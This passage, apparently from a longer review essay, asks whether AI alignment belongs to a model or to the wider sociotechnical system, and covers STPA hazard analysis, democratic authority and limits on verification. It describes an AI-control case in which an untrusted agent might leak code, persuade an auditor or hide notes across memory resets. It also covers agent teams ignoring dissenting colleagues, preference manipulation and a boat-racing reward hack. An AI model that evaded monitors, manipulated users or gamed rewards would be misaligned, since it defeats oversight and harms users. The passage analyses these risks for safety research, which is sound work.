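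One reply is that sociotechnical researchers have always studied workers, who have aims of their own. The groups on the conventional face competed for money and quietly colluded over the extra work they made for each other. Perhaps a model with aims is more like a new member of the crew than like the coal cutter. But shared pay helped the composite crew cooperate because the men wanted money, and nobody knows what would do the same for a model. Cherns's principle is also riskier to apply to a model, because testers can so far measure its dispositions only roughly. Leaving a decision to miners is reasonable partly because a mistake could bring the roof down on them. The principle is safer to apply to the clerks in the housing office, who need enough freedom to overrule the assistant.

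Winner's example of the atom bomb suggests a better reply. A model that might pursue aims of its own may be one of those technologies that need strict control no matter who owns them. This reply keeps the tradition's interest in power, but it is also a partial concession to the property view, because the reason for the control would lie in the machine.

Andrus and colleagues acknowledge the danger, writing that autonomous systems bring the possibility of catastrophic failure into areas that only human judgement could previously handle. Their approach would ask who chose the objective, who set the system's boundary and who decided to hand over the task. Those questions help to assign responsibility and to find the moment when people could have chosen differently, but they don't help an operator find out whether the model now running has a hidden aim. Actor-network theory, a branch of science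 and technology studies that counts machines as actors, doesn't help with this either. Bruno Latour, one of its founders, applied the idea to an automatic door-closer, which acts in the sense that it does a porter's job but has no hidden aim to detect.

The findings about people carry over more easily. Like the 14 groups at the coal face, a developer, a software supplier and a housing office can each meet their own targets while tenants get bad advice. People will also let a good arrangement lapse, whatever machine they are using.

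The tradition has a poor record of changing the technology, however. Guest and colleagues cite a 1982 review of 134 American experiments, of which 53 per cent introduced self-managing groups and only 16 per cent involved any technical change. Researchers had promised to design work groups and equipment together, but they mostly reorganised the groups. People who apply their ideas to AI could make the same mistake by setting up committees and complaint procedures without trying to improve the model.

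Allsop and Wray report in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that the miners' group autonomy survived new machines and pay systems, and ended only with full automation and the surveillance that came with it. This suggests that the longwall method destroyed less of this autonomy than Trist and Bamforth thought, and that miners could bargain over how they worked with the machines as long as the work still required miners. If the same is true of AI, people will have less say in how they work with a model as it does more of the work alone.

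## Safety as a property of the whole system

At the conventional coal face, each group could do its job properly while the face as a whole fell behind. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a similar point about accidents in systems that rely on software. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, which *System safety engineering* (2014) discusses, she calls safety "a system property, not a component property".

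Leveson also describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and cannot be found by examining each part separately. A traffic jam is emergent in this sense, because inspecting each car in it would not reveal the jam. If Leveson is right, no test of a model alone can show that a deployed system is safe. Whether the same is true of alignment is a separate question, because a system can cause harm even when the model in it has no bad aims.

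### Accidents in which nothing breaks

"Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson explains in a report by the trade magazine Control. She thinks the traditional approach to investigating accidents misses these cases, because engineers look for a broken part or for a chain of events leading back to one failure. The natural remedy is then to make parts more reliable or to add spares.

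*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that needs its thrusters until it lands. Its legs vibrate as they unfold in the air, and the computer receives a false signal that the craft has landed. The computer switches off the thrusters, and the craft crashes. A more reliable computer would not have prevented the crash, because it would have responded to the signal in the same way.

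Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a problem of control. "Control" here covers anything that keeps behaviour within limits, including a command to a thruster, a physical barrier, a manager's order or a law. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies Leveson's work to AI, lists four things a controller needs:

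- a goal, including the safety limits it must enforce
- a way to affect the process it controls
- a way to observe that process
- a model of the process, meaning a picture of its current state and how it behaves

The process model in the spacecraft's computer incorrectly showed the craft on the ground. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because of this kind of mismatch between the process model and the actual state of the system.

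Controllers form a hierarchy. An operator controls a machine, managers control the operator, and regulators control the company, so a STAMP diagram can include all of them. This is a reason to regard institutions as a means to safety, but it doesn't establish the constitutive thesis that institutions are part of what alignment is.

### Two refunds for one coffee machine

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for using STAMP to find hazards before they cause an accident. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for people working on real systems. A hypothetical online shop can illustrate STPA's four steps. The shop's customer-service assistant reads complaints, looks up orders and can tell a payment program to refund up to £200.

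The analyst begins with losses, which are harms that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Suppose the shop's losses are paying money it doesn't owe and leaving a customer without money or service that it does owe. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. It is a hazard if the system can refund an order that it has already refunded, but a dishonest customer is not a hazard, because the shop can't control who writes in. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint that the shop must never refund the same order twice.

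Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. In this shop, the assistant sends instructions to the payment program, which reports each refund to the order record. The record updates overnight, and the assistant checks it before issuing a refund. Every Friday a fraud program looks for orders with more than one refund and blocks the customers' accounts. A manager sets the refund policy and reads a sample of conversations.

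The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some context. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could go wrong.

| What goes wrong | The assistant issues a refund | The fraud program blocks an account |
|---|---|---|
| No command | A customer never gets money they are owed | A swindler keeps collecting refunds |
| A command that should not happen | The shop pays twice for one order | An honest customer loses their account |
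| Wrong time or order | The refund goes out before the shop cancels a replacement, so the customer gets both | The block comes after the money has gone |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a refund is a single act | The block continues after the shop has cleared the customer |

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could arise. In one scenario for the double payment, a customer reports a faulty coffee machine on Monday morning, and the assistant refunds £120. The money takes days to reach the customer's bank, so that afternoon the customer complains again in a new conversation. The assistant has no memory of the first one. It checks the order record, which won't show the refund until that night, so the claim looks valid and unpaid. It refunds another £120. On Friday the fraud program finds the two refunds and blocks the account, so the customer can't report a broken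 kettle the following week.

Both losses happened even though every component met its specification. The model correctly applied the refund policy to the record it had. The payment program carried out valid instructions within its limit, the record updated on time, and the fraud program blocked an account with two refunds for one order. Both conversations would look polite and correct to the manager.

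The shop could add another model to check the assistant's decisions, but if that model read the same record, it would approve the same refund. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* recommends removing hazards without relying on this kind of redundancy. One option is an interlock, a device that makes an unsafe action impossible. Here, the payment program could reject a second refund for the same order number. The shop would have to change the program's specification, even though the program had worked exactly as intended.

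Dobbe discusses a real accident with some of the same features. In May 2016, a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode crashed into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers. They also found that the car's automated system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests either making the system able to detect crossing lorries or allowing its use only where missing one could not be dangerous.

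Someone who holds the property view can accept all this. The refund assistant was trying to do what the shop wanted, so on Christiano's definition it was aligned when it paid the second £120. The example shows that the safety of the service depends on more than the model. It supports the relational thesis only if "aligned" describes the service the customer gets as well as the model's aims.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

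Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes that investigators have already documented in other industries. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things, and the title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*.)

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a component, a rubber seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold. Kroll and colleagues are more interested in why people who knew about the danger couldn't prevent the launch. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision, described a "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gets used to a fault because it has not yet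 caused a disaster.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to dissent is not enough. Critics need protection, information and the power to affect decisions, and an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will stop a launch. Appointing a devil's advocate may not help much, since in experiments on teams the role had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality.

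The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to the reuse of an AI model. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that its success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX in important ways, and pilots did not know this. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Kroll and colleagues say safety work was neglected because of business pressure. An AI developer reasons as Boeing did if it assumes that a model that behaved well in one product will be safe in another with different tools, users and supervisors.

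Kroll and colleagues take most of their cases from disasters, so the cases can't show how often organisations with the same bad habits avoid disaster. They are also cautious about their own remedy, STAMP, and leave open whether it will work as well for AI, since developers specify much of a model's behaviour through examples instead of explicit rules. This makes it harder to tell whether a model has met its specification than it was for the shop's payment program. People may also mistake a system that has passed a detailed STAMP analysis for a safe one.

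Kroll and colleagues take a systems view of safety but use "alignment" much as the property view does. They treat a model's results on alignment benchmarks as facts about a component, which responsible design needs but which do not establish safety. They also reject discussion of AI as a disaster in itself because they think it distracts from the risks of real systems. Leveson's method does not require rejecting it, and one analyst using the method has listed a model's theft of secret code as a hazard.

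### An untrusted agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The system was an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's code. The sketch relied on "AI control", an approach that uses safeguards to prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. The safeguards included a weaker but more trusted model that looked for suspicious work, a human auditor, and regular resets of the agent's memory.

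Mylius drew the control structure, listed unsafe actions, and traced four of them to possible causes.

| Unsafe action | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| The safety team is slow to shut the agent down after it tries to send code out | The company is in a hurry to finish the research, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
| A memory reset does not work | The software has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory has gone |
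| The auditor approves malicious work | The agent can send the auditor persuasive messages, and nobody checks the auditor's decision |
| The agent keeps information through a reset | It hides notes in files that it has permission to edit |

Mylius reports that the analysis made explicit several organisational, human and technical causes, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. It also drew attention to missing feedback, such as the lack of a check on the memory reset. Two of the four scenarios require an agent with aims of its own, but the slow shutdown would be dangerous even if the attempt to send code out came from a misunderstanding.

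The comparison is not a fair test of the methods, and Mylius does not present it as one. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius allows that another systematic method might find the same causes. The analysis also did not use details of a real company's system. A Google pilot that Mylius describes is better evidence that STPA is practical. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

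Mylius's analysis partly answers the objection that sociotechnical methods suit coal cutters better than machines with hidden aims. Mylius does not assume that the agent is aligned, and examines how the rest of the system could limit the damage if it isn't. But a capable agent with hidden aims might look for exactly the scenario that the analyst missed, whereas the shop's order record could not look for weaknesses in the refund policy.

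### When aligned agents work together

Suppose instead that a company uses several copies of a model that behaves well alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the good behaviour carries over. Their "ethics score" measures how closely an agent's work follows its developer's published standards, so it is closer to a measure of alignment than the shop's losses are. They do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

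They set 12 tasks in which business success could conflict with those standards. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In one, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits by 25 per cent and had noticed that poorer customers and some minority communities brought in more money through refinancing and late fees. A team of agents in different roles, such as research director and web-search intern, exchanged emails before one wrote a proposal. For comparison, a single agent received a list of the roles and simulated the discussion.

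Seven models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using a business rubric and an ethics rubric adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. When the agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business but an average of 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received high ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated single agents higher on ethics, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

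The other two tasks were to write software that recommended news and software that chose which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In one run of the news task, 20 per cent of the single agent's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 88 per cent of the team's. The team's choices also attracted more views, 4.1 million against 2.7 million. One team member had promised in a document to minimise misinformation, while another had written code that ranked likely misinformation first. Neither could see the other's work, so this looks more like poor coordination than a shared bad aim.

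The transcripts showed similar problems elsewhere. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs and often left out the ethical limits. In the consulting teams, some agents ignored colleagues who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The figures below are the difference between a team's ethics score and a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

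| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared on every task except the news task, where both improved by the same amount.

These results partly support both views. The Opus 4.1 teams used the same weights as the single agents, yet a good score for the model working alone was a poor guide to how a team of copies would behave, which supports the relational thesis. But new weights nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings without any redesign of the teams, so the ability to behave well in a team may be partly a trait of the model. Shen and colleagues also found that varying the size, structure and roles of 90 consulting teams made comparatively little difference, which weakens the hope of solving the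 problem by reorganising the agents.

For two OpenAI models, Shen and colleagues found no general gap in ethics between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in teams, while GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The human raters were not specialists in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal. The researchers also designed the tasks to create a conflict between profit and good conduct. Their evidence does support their claim, which is only that there are realistic cases in which a single agent meets the developer's standards and a team does not.

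### Sound parts and disputed losses

One objection to the systems view is that a model may be sound or unsound whatever safety standard exists. Suppose a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard. The same car with the same rod would be equally safe in a world without the standard. It may be foolish to use an uncertified rod, but the lack of a certificate does not weaken the metal. Likewise, people who say a model is unsafe because it is untested confuse safety with grounds for confidence.

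The objection is right about that confusion, but Leveson can accept that rods have strength. A useful standard for strength specifies a load, a range of temperatures and a period of use, and a rod that is strong enough for a small car may snap in a lorry. Calling a part "safe" is likewise incomplete without naming a use. Some parts may be bad in almost every use, and a model that tried to take control from its operators could be one of them, but the whole system might still be safe if other parts could contain it. Dobbe quotes Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. AI control depends on the claim that a system can be safe without a highly reliable model.

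A harder objection is that STPA begins with an agreed list of losses. Nobody involved in a flight wants the plane to crash, but people often disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019) defines losses broadly enough to include deaths, pollution and harm to a business, so a company can fill the list with its own concerns. All six losses in Mylius's analysis are losses to the AI company, though he notes that a full study might include others, such as damage to national security.

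The omission can be disastrous. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved an automated risk classification system. Many families had to sell their homes or vehicles. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included what a false accusation would do to a family. An analyst who listed undetected fraud as the only loss could have completed all four steps of STPA without considering the harm to families.

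Kroll and colleagues reply that people have always had to argue about which losses count, even in engineering. The car industry used to discuss safety in terms of drivers and roads. Nader wanted the industry to also count injuries to pedestrians and to passengers thrown against the inside of the car in a crash. Kroll and colleagues want democratic discussion of what counts as a loss in AI too. A written list helps because people can see whose losses are missing from it. They can also agree on some items, such as the double refund, without sharing a complete theory of what the shop owes its customers.

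This reply works less well when preventing one person's loss causes another's. If the shop demands a photograph of every faulty item, it will pay fewer false claims but turn away some honest customers who can't provide one. STPA can reveal both effects, but it has no rule for deciding how many honest customers the shop may turn away to stop one false claim.

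## Why the target of alignment may never be settled

STPA starts from a list of losses, and whoever writes the list is likely to leave something out. People who draft contracts have the same problem, which lawyers and economists have studied for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use that research to argue that nobody can write down in advance everything they want from an AI system, however careful they are.

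### Peas, boxes and a vase

A complete contract would set out what each side must do in every possible circumstance, but real contracts leave many circumstances out. Under an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the seller doesn't expect to owe peas if a hurricane wipes out the crop, and the buyer doesn't expect to pay for rotten ones, though neither condition is written down. People can't foresee every circumstance, and covering the ones they do foresee may not be worth the effort. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

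Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find much the same gaps in reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's actions during training. Designers overlook side effects, leave things out to save effort, or want behavior that no known method can teach. They may also plan to revise the reward after seeing what it produces. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

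Adding measurable goals to the reward doesn't necessarily help. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have shown that it can be better to pay them a flat salary.

Contracts work despite their gaps because people don't rely on the wording alone. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. It is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and customs supply implied terms. A worker who breaks the vase may be fired, feel ashamed, or have to pay for it.

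A machine can't be given a full list of a community's norms for the same reason that a contract can't be complete, which is that neither can cover every circumstance. Nobody will mind if a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, unless perhaps the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to learn to predict how a community would judge an act, whatever its norms are, and to count expected disapproval against the act. They leave open whether people will also need special legal institutions to settle doubtful cases for robots.

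Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing in 2018 about systems with hand-designed rewards. A present-day language model has been trained on so many accounts of broken things and angry owners that it probably doesn't need to be taught separately not to break vases. But the worker can also be penalized for breaking one, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that outside penalties are hard to transfer to a machine. When the housing assistant gives bad advice, any penalty has to fall on the city or the developer.

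### What people want, and when

Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying a target into a normative, an epistemic and a dynamic problem.

The normative problem is deciding what the system should aim at when people's values differ and even one person's values can conflict. Even a narrow aim such as removing bias from a language system requires judgement. In one well-known project, researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning. Großmann thinks seeking a fair procedure for choosing principles is more plausible than seeking the one correct set of values, but people would then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.

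The epistemic problem is finding out what people actually want and what an action will lead to. Behaviour is incomplete evidence of either. A tenant who asks the housing assistant how to leave a flat quickly may have found a better one or may be afraid of the landlord.

The dynamic problem is that the target changes. Many people now reject views about gender, sexuality or acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago. Research might reduce the epistemic problem and a vote might settle the normative one, but the results of both can go out of date.

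Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome. The housing assistant might give a tenant sound advice, and the tenant might still lose the case because a witness lied. A system with bad aims might do no harm because nobody believed it. Judging misalignment by people's intentions makes this problem worse, because people can easily reconstruct their intentions afterwards and describe almost any harm as "unintended". If every harm counts as misalignment, calling a harm misalignment doesn't help explain why it happened.

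Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. This might have been aligned by the standards of the time. But if transformers later caused great harm, the system would be misaligned when judged by consequences, and nobody can say how many years to wait before such a judgement is final. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann's rule that people should fix the target in advance avoids it for AI systems.

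This rule seems to conflict with the claim that the target won't stay fixed. The two are compatible if every verdict applies as of a particular date, like January's verdict on the housing assistant. But that weakens Großmann's claim that alignment is not well defined, because alignment would still have a target on any given date.

### When an assistant changes its user

The AI system itself may also shift the target, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Suppose leaving him alone scores zero. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first day of seeing them at −100. They turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later day at +100.

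| Day of conspiracy theories | Bob's rating that day | Total of Bob's daily ratings | Total by Bob's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +100 | −300 |
| 4 | +100 | +200 | −400 |

In a hypothetical example, a system trained to maximise the total of a user's daily ratings will start showing the user, Bob, conspiracy theories if it plans at least three days ahead. By the fourth day its total is 200, but it would be −400 if judged by the preferences Bob had when he first switched the system on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

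Other ways of scoring the system also have faults. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the system gains from changing his mind, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this rule because people rate an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery. If only his initial opinion counts, a Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist will remain one, and if he recovers by himself, the system will try to make him one again. A more cautious rule lets the system act only when every possible version of Bob would like the result at least as much as if it had done nothing, and in this example the system would do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

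We cannot tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. With the same figures, Bob could be a child who hates practising the piano and grows up glad that a teacher made him do it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can change our view of who is right. Their example demonstrates an incentive, but it doesn't show how often AI systems change people's values in practice.

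### Proofs about the worst case

Even if people agree on a target and write it down exactly, they still have to check that a system meets it, and several theorems limit how well they can do this.

The broadest impossibility result is that no verifier can work for every AI system, where a verifier is a program that examines a system's code and correctly reports whether the system will always behave acceptably. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument. Suppose such a verifier existed. Someone could then build a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verdict would be wrong either way. The argument applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computer programs can determine about other programs.

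The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory. Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment* that it doesn't strictly apply to language models in use, which have a limited context and finite numerical precision. A weaker result is more relevant. Many neural networks consist largely of units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit is either on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Proving that a network never breaks a rule could mean working through a huge number of these combinations. The problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone finds it, but nobody knows a method that can always find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time.

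A worst-case theorem is about the hardest examples of a problem, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. *Reluplex* (2017), which researchers cite for the NP-completeness result, also presents a program that saves work by considering a neuron's on and off cases separately only when it has to. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this program verified safety properties of a neural network that controlled a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the traditional engineering sense, which is hard to reconcile with the aircraft network. Yao counts a system as safe only if someone proves that no possible input could make it cause a catastrophe. That is a reasonable demand for some systems but far too strict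 for others.

Agarwal adds a limit on testing. Consider a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is above a hidden threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is 0.05 or lower. A system with a threshold of 0.04 and another with a threshold of 0.06 will agree on every number outside that range, so a tester who never asks about a number inside it can't tell which one is aligned. Agarwal argues more generally that a method of checking cannot have all three of the following qualities, though it can have any two:

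- soundness, which means never passing a misaligned system
- completeness, which means never failing an aligned system
- a reasonable running time

Yet a tester who knows where the boundary lies can settle nearly every case in this example with one question. If a system answers "yes" to 0.05, its threshold is lower and it is aligned. If it answers "no", it is misaligned, unless its threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal calculates how much a tester must miss by placing the boundary in the widest gap between the tester's questions. People who test language models may well be in that worse position, because nobody can say exactly where good legal advice ends and bad advice begins. If so, alignment is hard to check partly because its target is hard to specify.

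Melo and colleagues suggest building systems whose good behaviour follows from their design. For example, a second program could check every output and replace any that fails with a harmless stock reply. If both programs always finish running, the combined system's outputs are certain to pass the check. The researchers admit that the main practical difficulty is writing the checking program.

A safety certificate can also become invalid when the system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will survive the next change. The paper allows that people could in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although this might take impractically long. They would have to repeat the verification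 after every change. This gives the maintenance thesis some mathematical support, but only for systems whose behaviour keeps changing.

### A hundred failures a day

Developers who can't prove that a system never fails can try to make its failures rare. Suppose one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If those systems hold a billion conversations a day, the number of failures is

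1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 a day

or 36,500 a year.

Such failures are hard to find before release. If one conversation in ten million fails, a developer who runs a million test conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would need about 30 million realistic test conversations without a failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed, because a claim of safety must rule those cases out. At a billion conversations a day, a 0.1 per cent failure rate would mean a million failures daily.

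Großmann gives reasons to expect worse than this calculation suggests. If AI systems can copy themselves, one failure may spread to many others, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each failure does. A hundred bad recipes a day would be tolerable, but if one failure in a million led to a catastrophe, a hundred failures a day would produce one about every 27 years.

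Alignment can therefore be good enough even if it is never finished. A water company never finishes purifying water, yet its customers can safely drink the tap water. Großmann agrees that many uses of AI don't require perfect behaviour. One bad reply in ten million would be an excellent record for the housing assistant, but a single failure could be too many for the systems that MIRI worries about.

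### Deferring to a target that moves

Christiano's definition of alignment can accommodate a changing target. If someone wants apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday, an assistant that tries to do what that person wants will buy different fruit but keep the same aim. On this view, developers need a model that keeps finding out what people value and accepts correction, so they don't have to know in advance what people will value in 2040. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an agent that is uncertain about its goal may value human input, while a powerful agent with a fixed goal may resist attempts to change it. Openness to correction therefore matters even more if people will keep revising the target.

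Some people on online forums call it a category mistake to talk of "solving" alignment because, like marriage or international peace, it needs continuing work. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to write a final list of human values, but a weaker one to the search for a model that defers to people. Deference is like willingness to listen in a marriage, a trait that a husband or wife can have or lack and that makes the continuing work easier.

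The AI's own aims might change too. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that designers of such a system would have to design what guides its aims as they develop, so that those aims reach an equilibrium in which the system behaves in line with human values. This kind of process could end at that equilibrium.

Deference is hard in a case like Bob's because the system has to choose between the earlier and the later Bob, and its own actions affect what the later Bob will want. A ban on influencing users would not solve this, because people sometimes want to be influenced, as when they go to a teacher or therapist in order to change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and AI systems might learn to do the same.

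The argument from changing targets supports the maintenance thesis well, because people need to check a model again when their values or laws change, even if its weights stay the same. It supports the relational thesis less well, because defenders of the property view can add a target and a date to their definition of alignment, just as they can add a range of settings. This is harder when deployment itself changes the target, since nobody can then state the future target without predicting how the system will affect its users. Defenders of the property view can still reply that a tendency to manipulate those users is a property of the model.

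Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building a machine that can predict a community's judgements. Their comparison with contracts seems to support the constitutive thesis, because courts and customs supply terms that the parties left out. But in their proposal, institutions are a source of information for the machine, and alignment depends on how well it uses that information. The proposal helps least when the community is divided, because even if the machine predicted perfectly how each side would judge it, someone would still need the authority to decide which judgement it should follow.

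## Democratic control as part of what alignment means

In a divided community, the public could decide whose judgement an AI system should follow. The instrumental reason for giving the public this authority is that people who live with an AI system know things its designers don't, so their help leads to better rules. The constitutive reason is that a system whose rules lack legitimate authority is not aligned with the public, however good the rules are.

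### A company with good rules

Suppose a company's assistant has millions of users and follows forty rules. The staff wrote the rules with great care, and nine in ten people would approve of every one. But nobody outside the company had any say in them, and the company can change them at any time.

On the instrumental claim, participation is a way to get good rules, and the company has done nothing wrong so far because it got good rules another way. It may have been lucky and may not be lucky again, so it still has a reason to consult people, but that doesn't make today's assistant misaligned.

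Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find that both kinds of argument need more support than they usually get. One instrumental argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. And the theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, whereas a common reason for voting on values is that nobody can be sure there is one.

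The constitutive claim does not depend on results. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for it is based on coercion. If a shopping assistant won't buy meat because of its rules, whoever wrote the rules is using the assistant to restrict what the user can do. But if the user can easily buy meat elsewhere, this is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. The company with forty rules therefore coerces nobody as long as its customers can leave. It may start to coerce them if its assistant becomes the only practical way to shop.

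Suppose the company's last competitor closes. The assistant has the same weights and gives the same replies, but its users now have nowhere else to go. If alignment requires legitimate authority wherever there is coercion, the assistant has become misaligned without changing, which is an odd result. Someone who holds the property view will say that this confuses alignment with legitimacy. A supporter of the constitutive thesis can compare the users to the subjects of a good king, who are well governed but have no remedy if his successor is cruel. The two sides agree on the facts and disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Still, "aligned with the public" suggests more than "acceptable to the public", and a company that makes the stronger claim should be able to say who authorised its rules.

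The company might instead justify its rules by a method for acting under moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be correct. If a rule scores +10 under a theory weighted at 70 per cent and −40 under one weighted at 30 per cent, its total is 7 − 12 = −5, and the company should drop it. The company could offer its users this calculation as a reason, but they would still have no say in the decision.

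Steingrüber and Baum also suggest keeping several differently aligned AI systems available, so that nobody is forced to use a particular one. That could work for shopping assistants, but a tenant has only one city housing office. Gabriel argued in a 2022 essay that AI systems in certain social roles must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. The housing assistant is a better candidate for that standard than a shopping assistant that has competitors.

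### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel later built this demand for justification into an account of alignment itself. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reject two common targets for alignment, human intentions and the rule that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They think both give too little guidance to systems used in many settings by people with different interests. When a letting agent asks the housing assistant to rank applicants, "be helpful" doesn't settle whom it should help. They also think both targets are justified in the wrong way, because neither addresses the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. In their account, AI should be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process.

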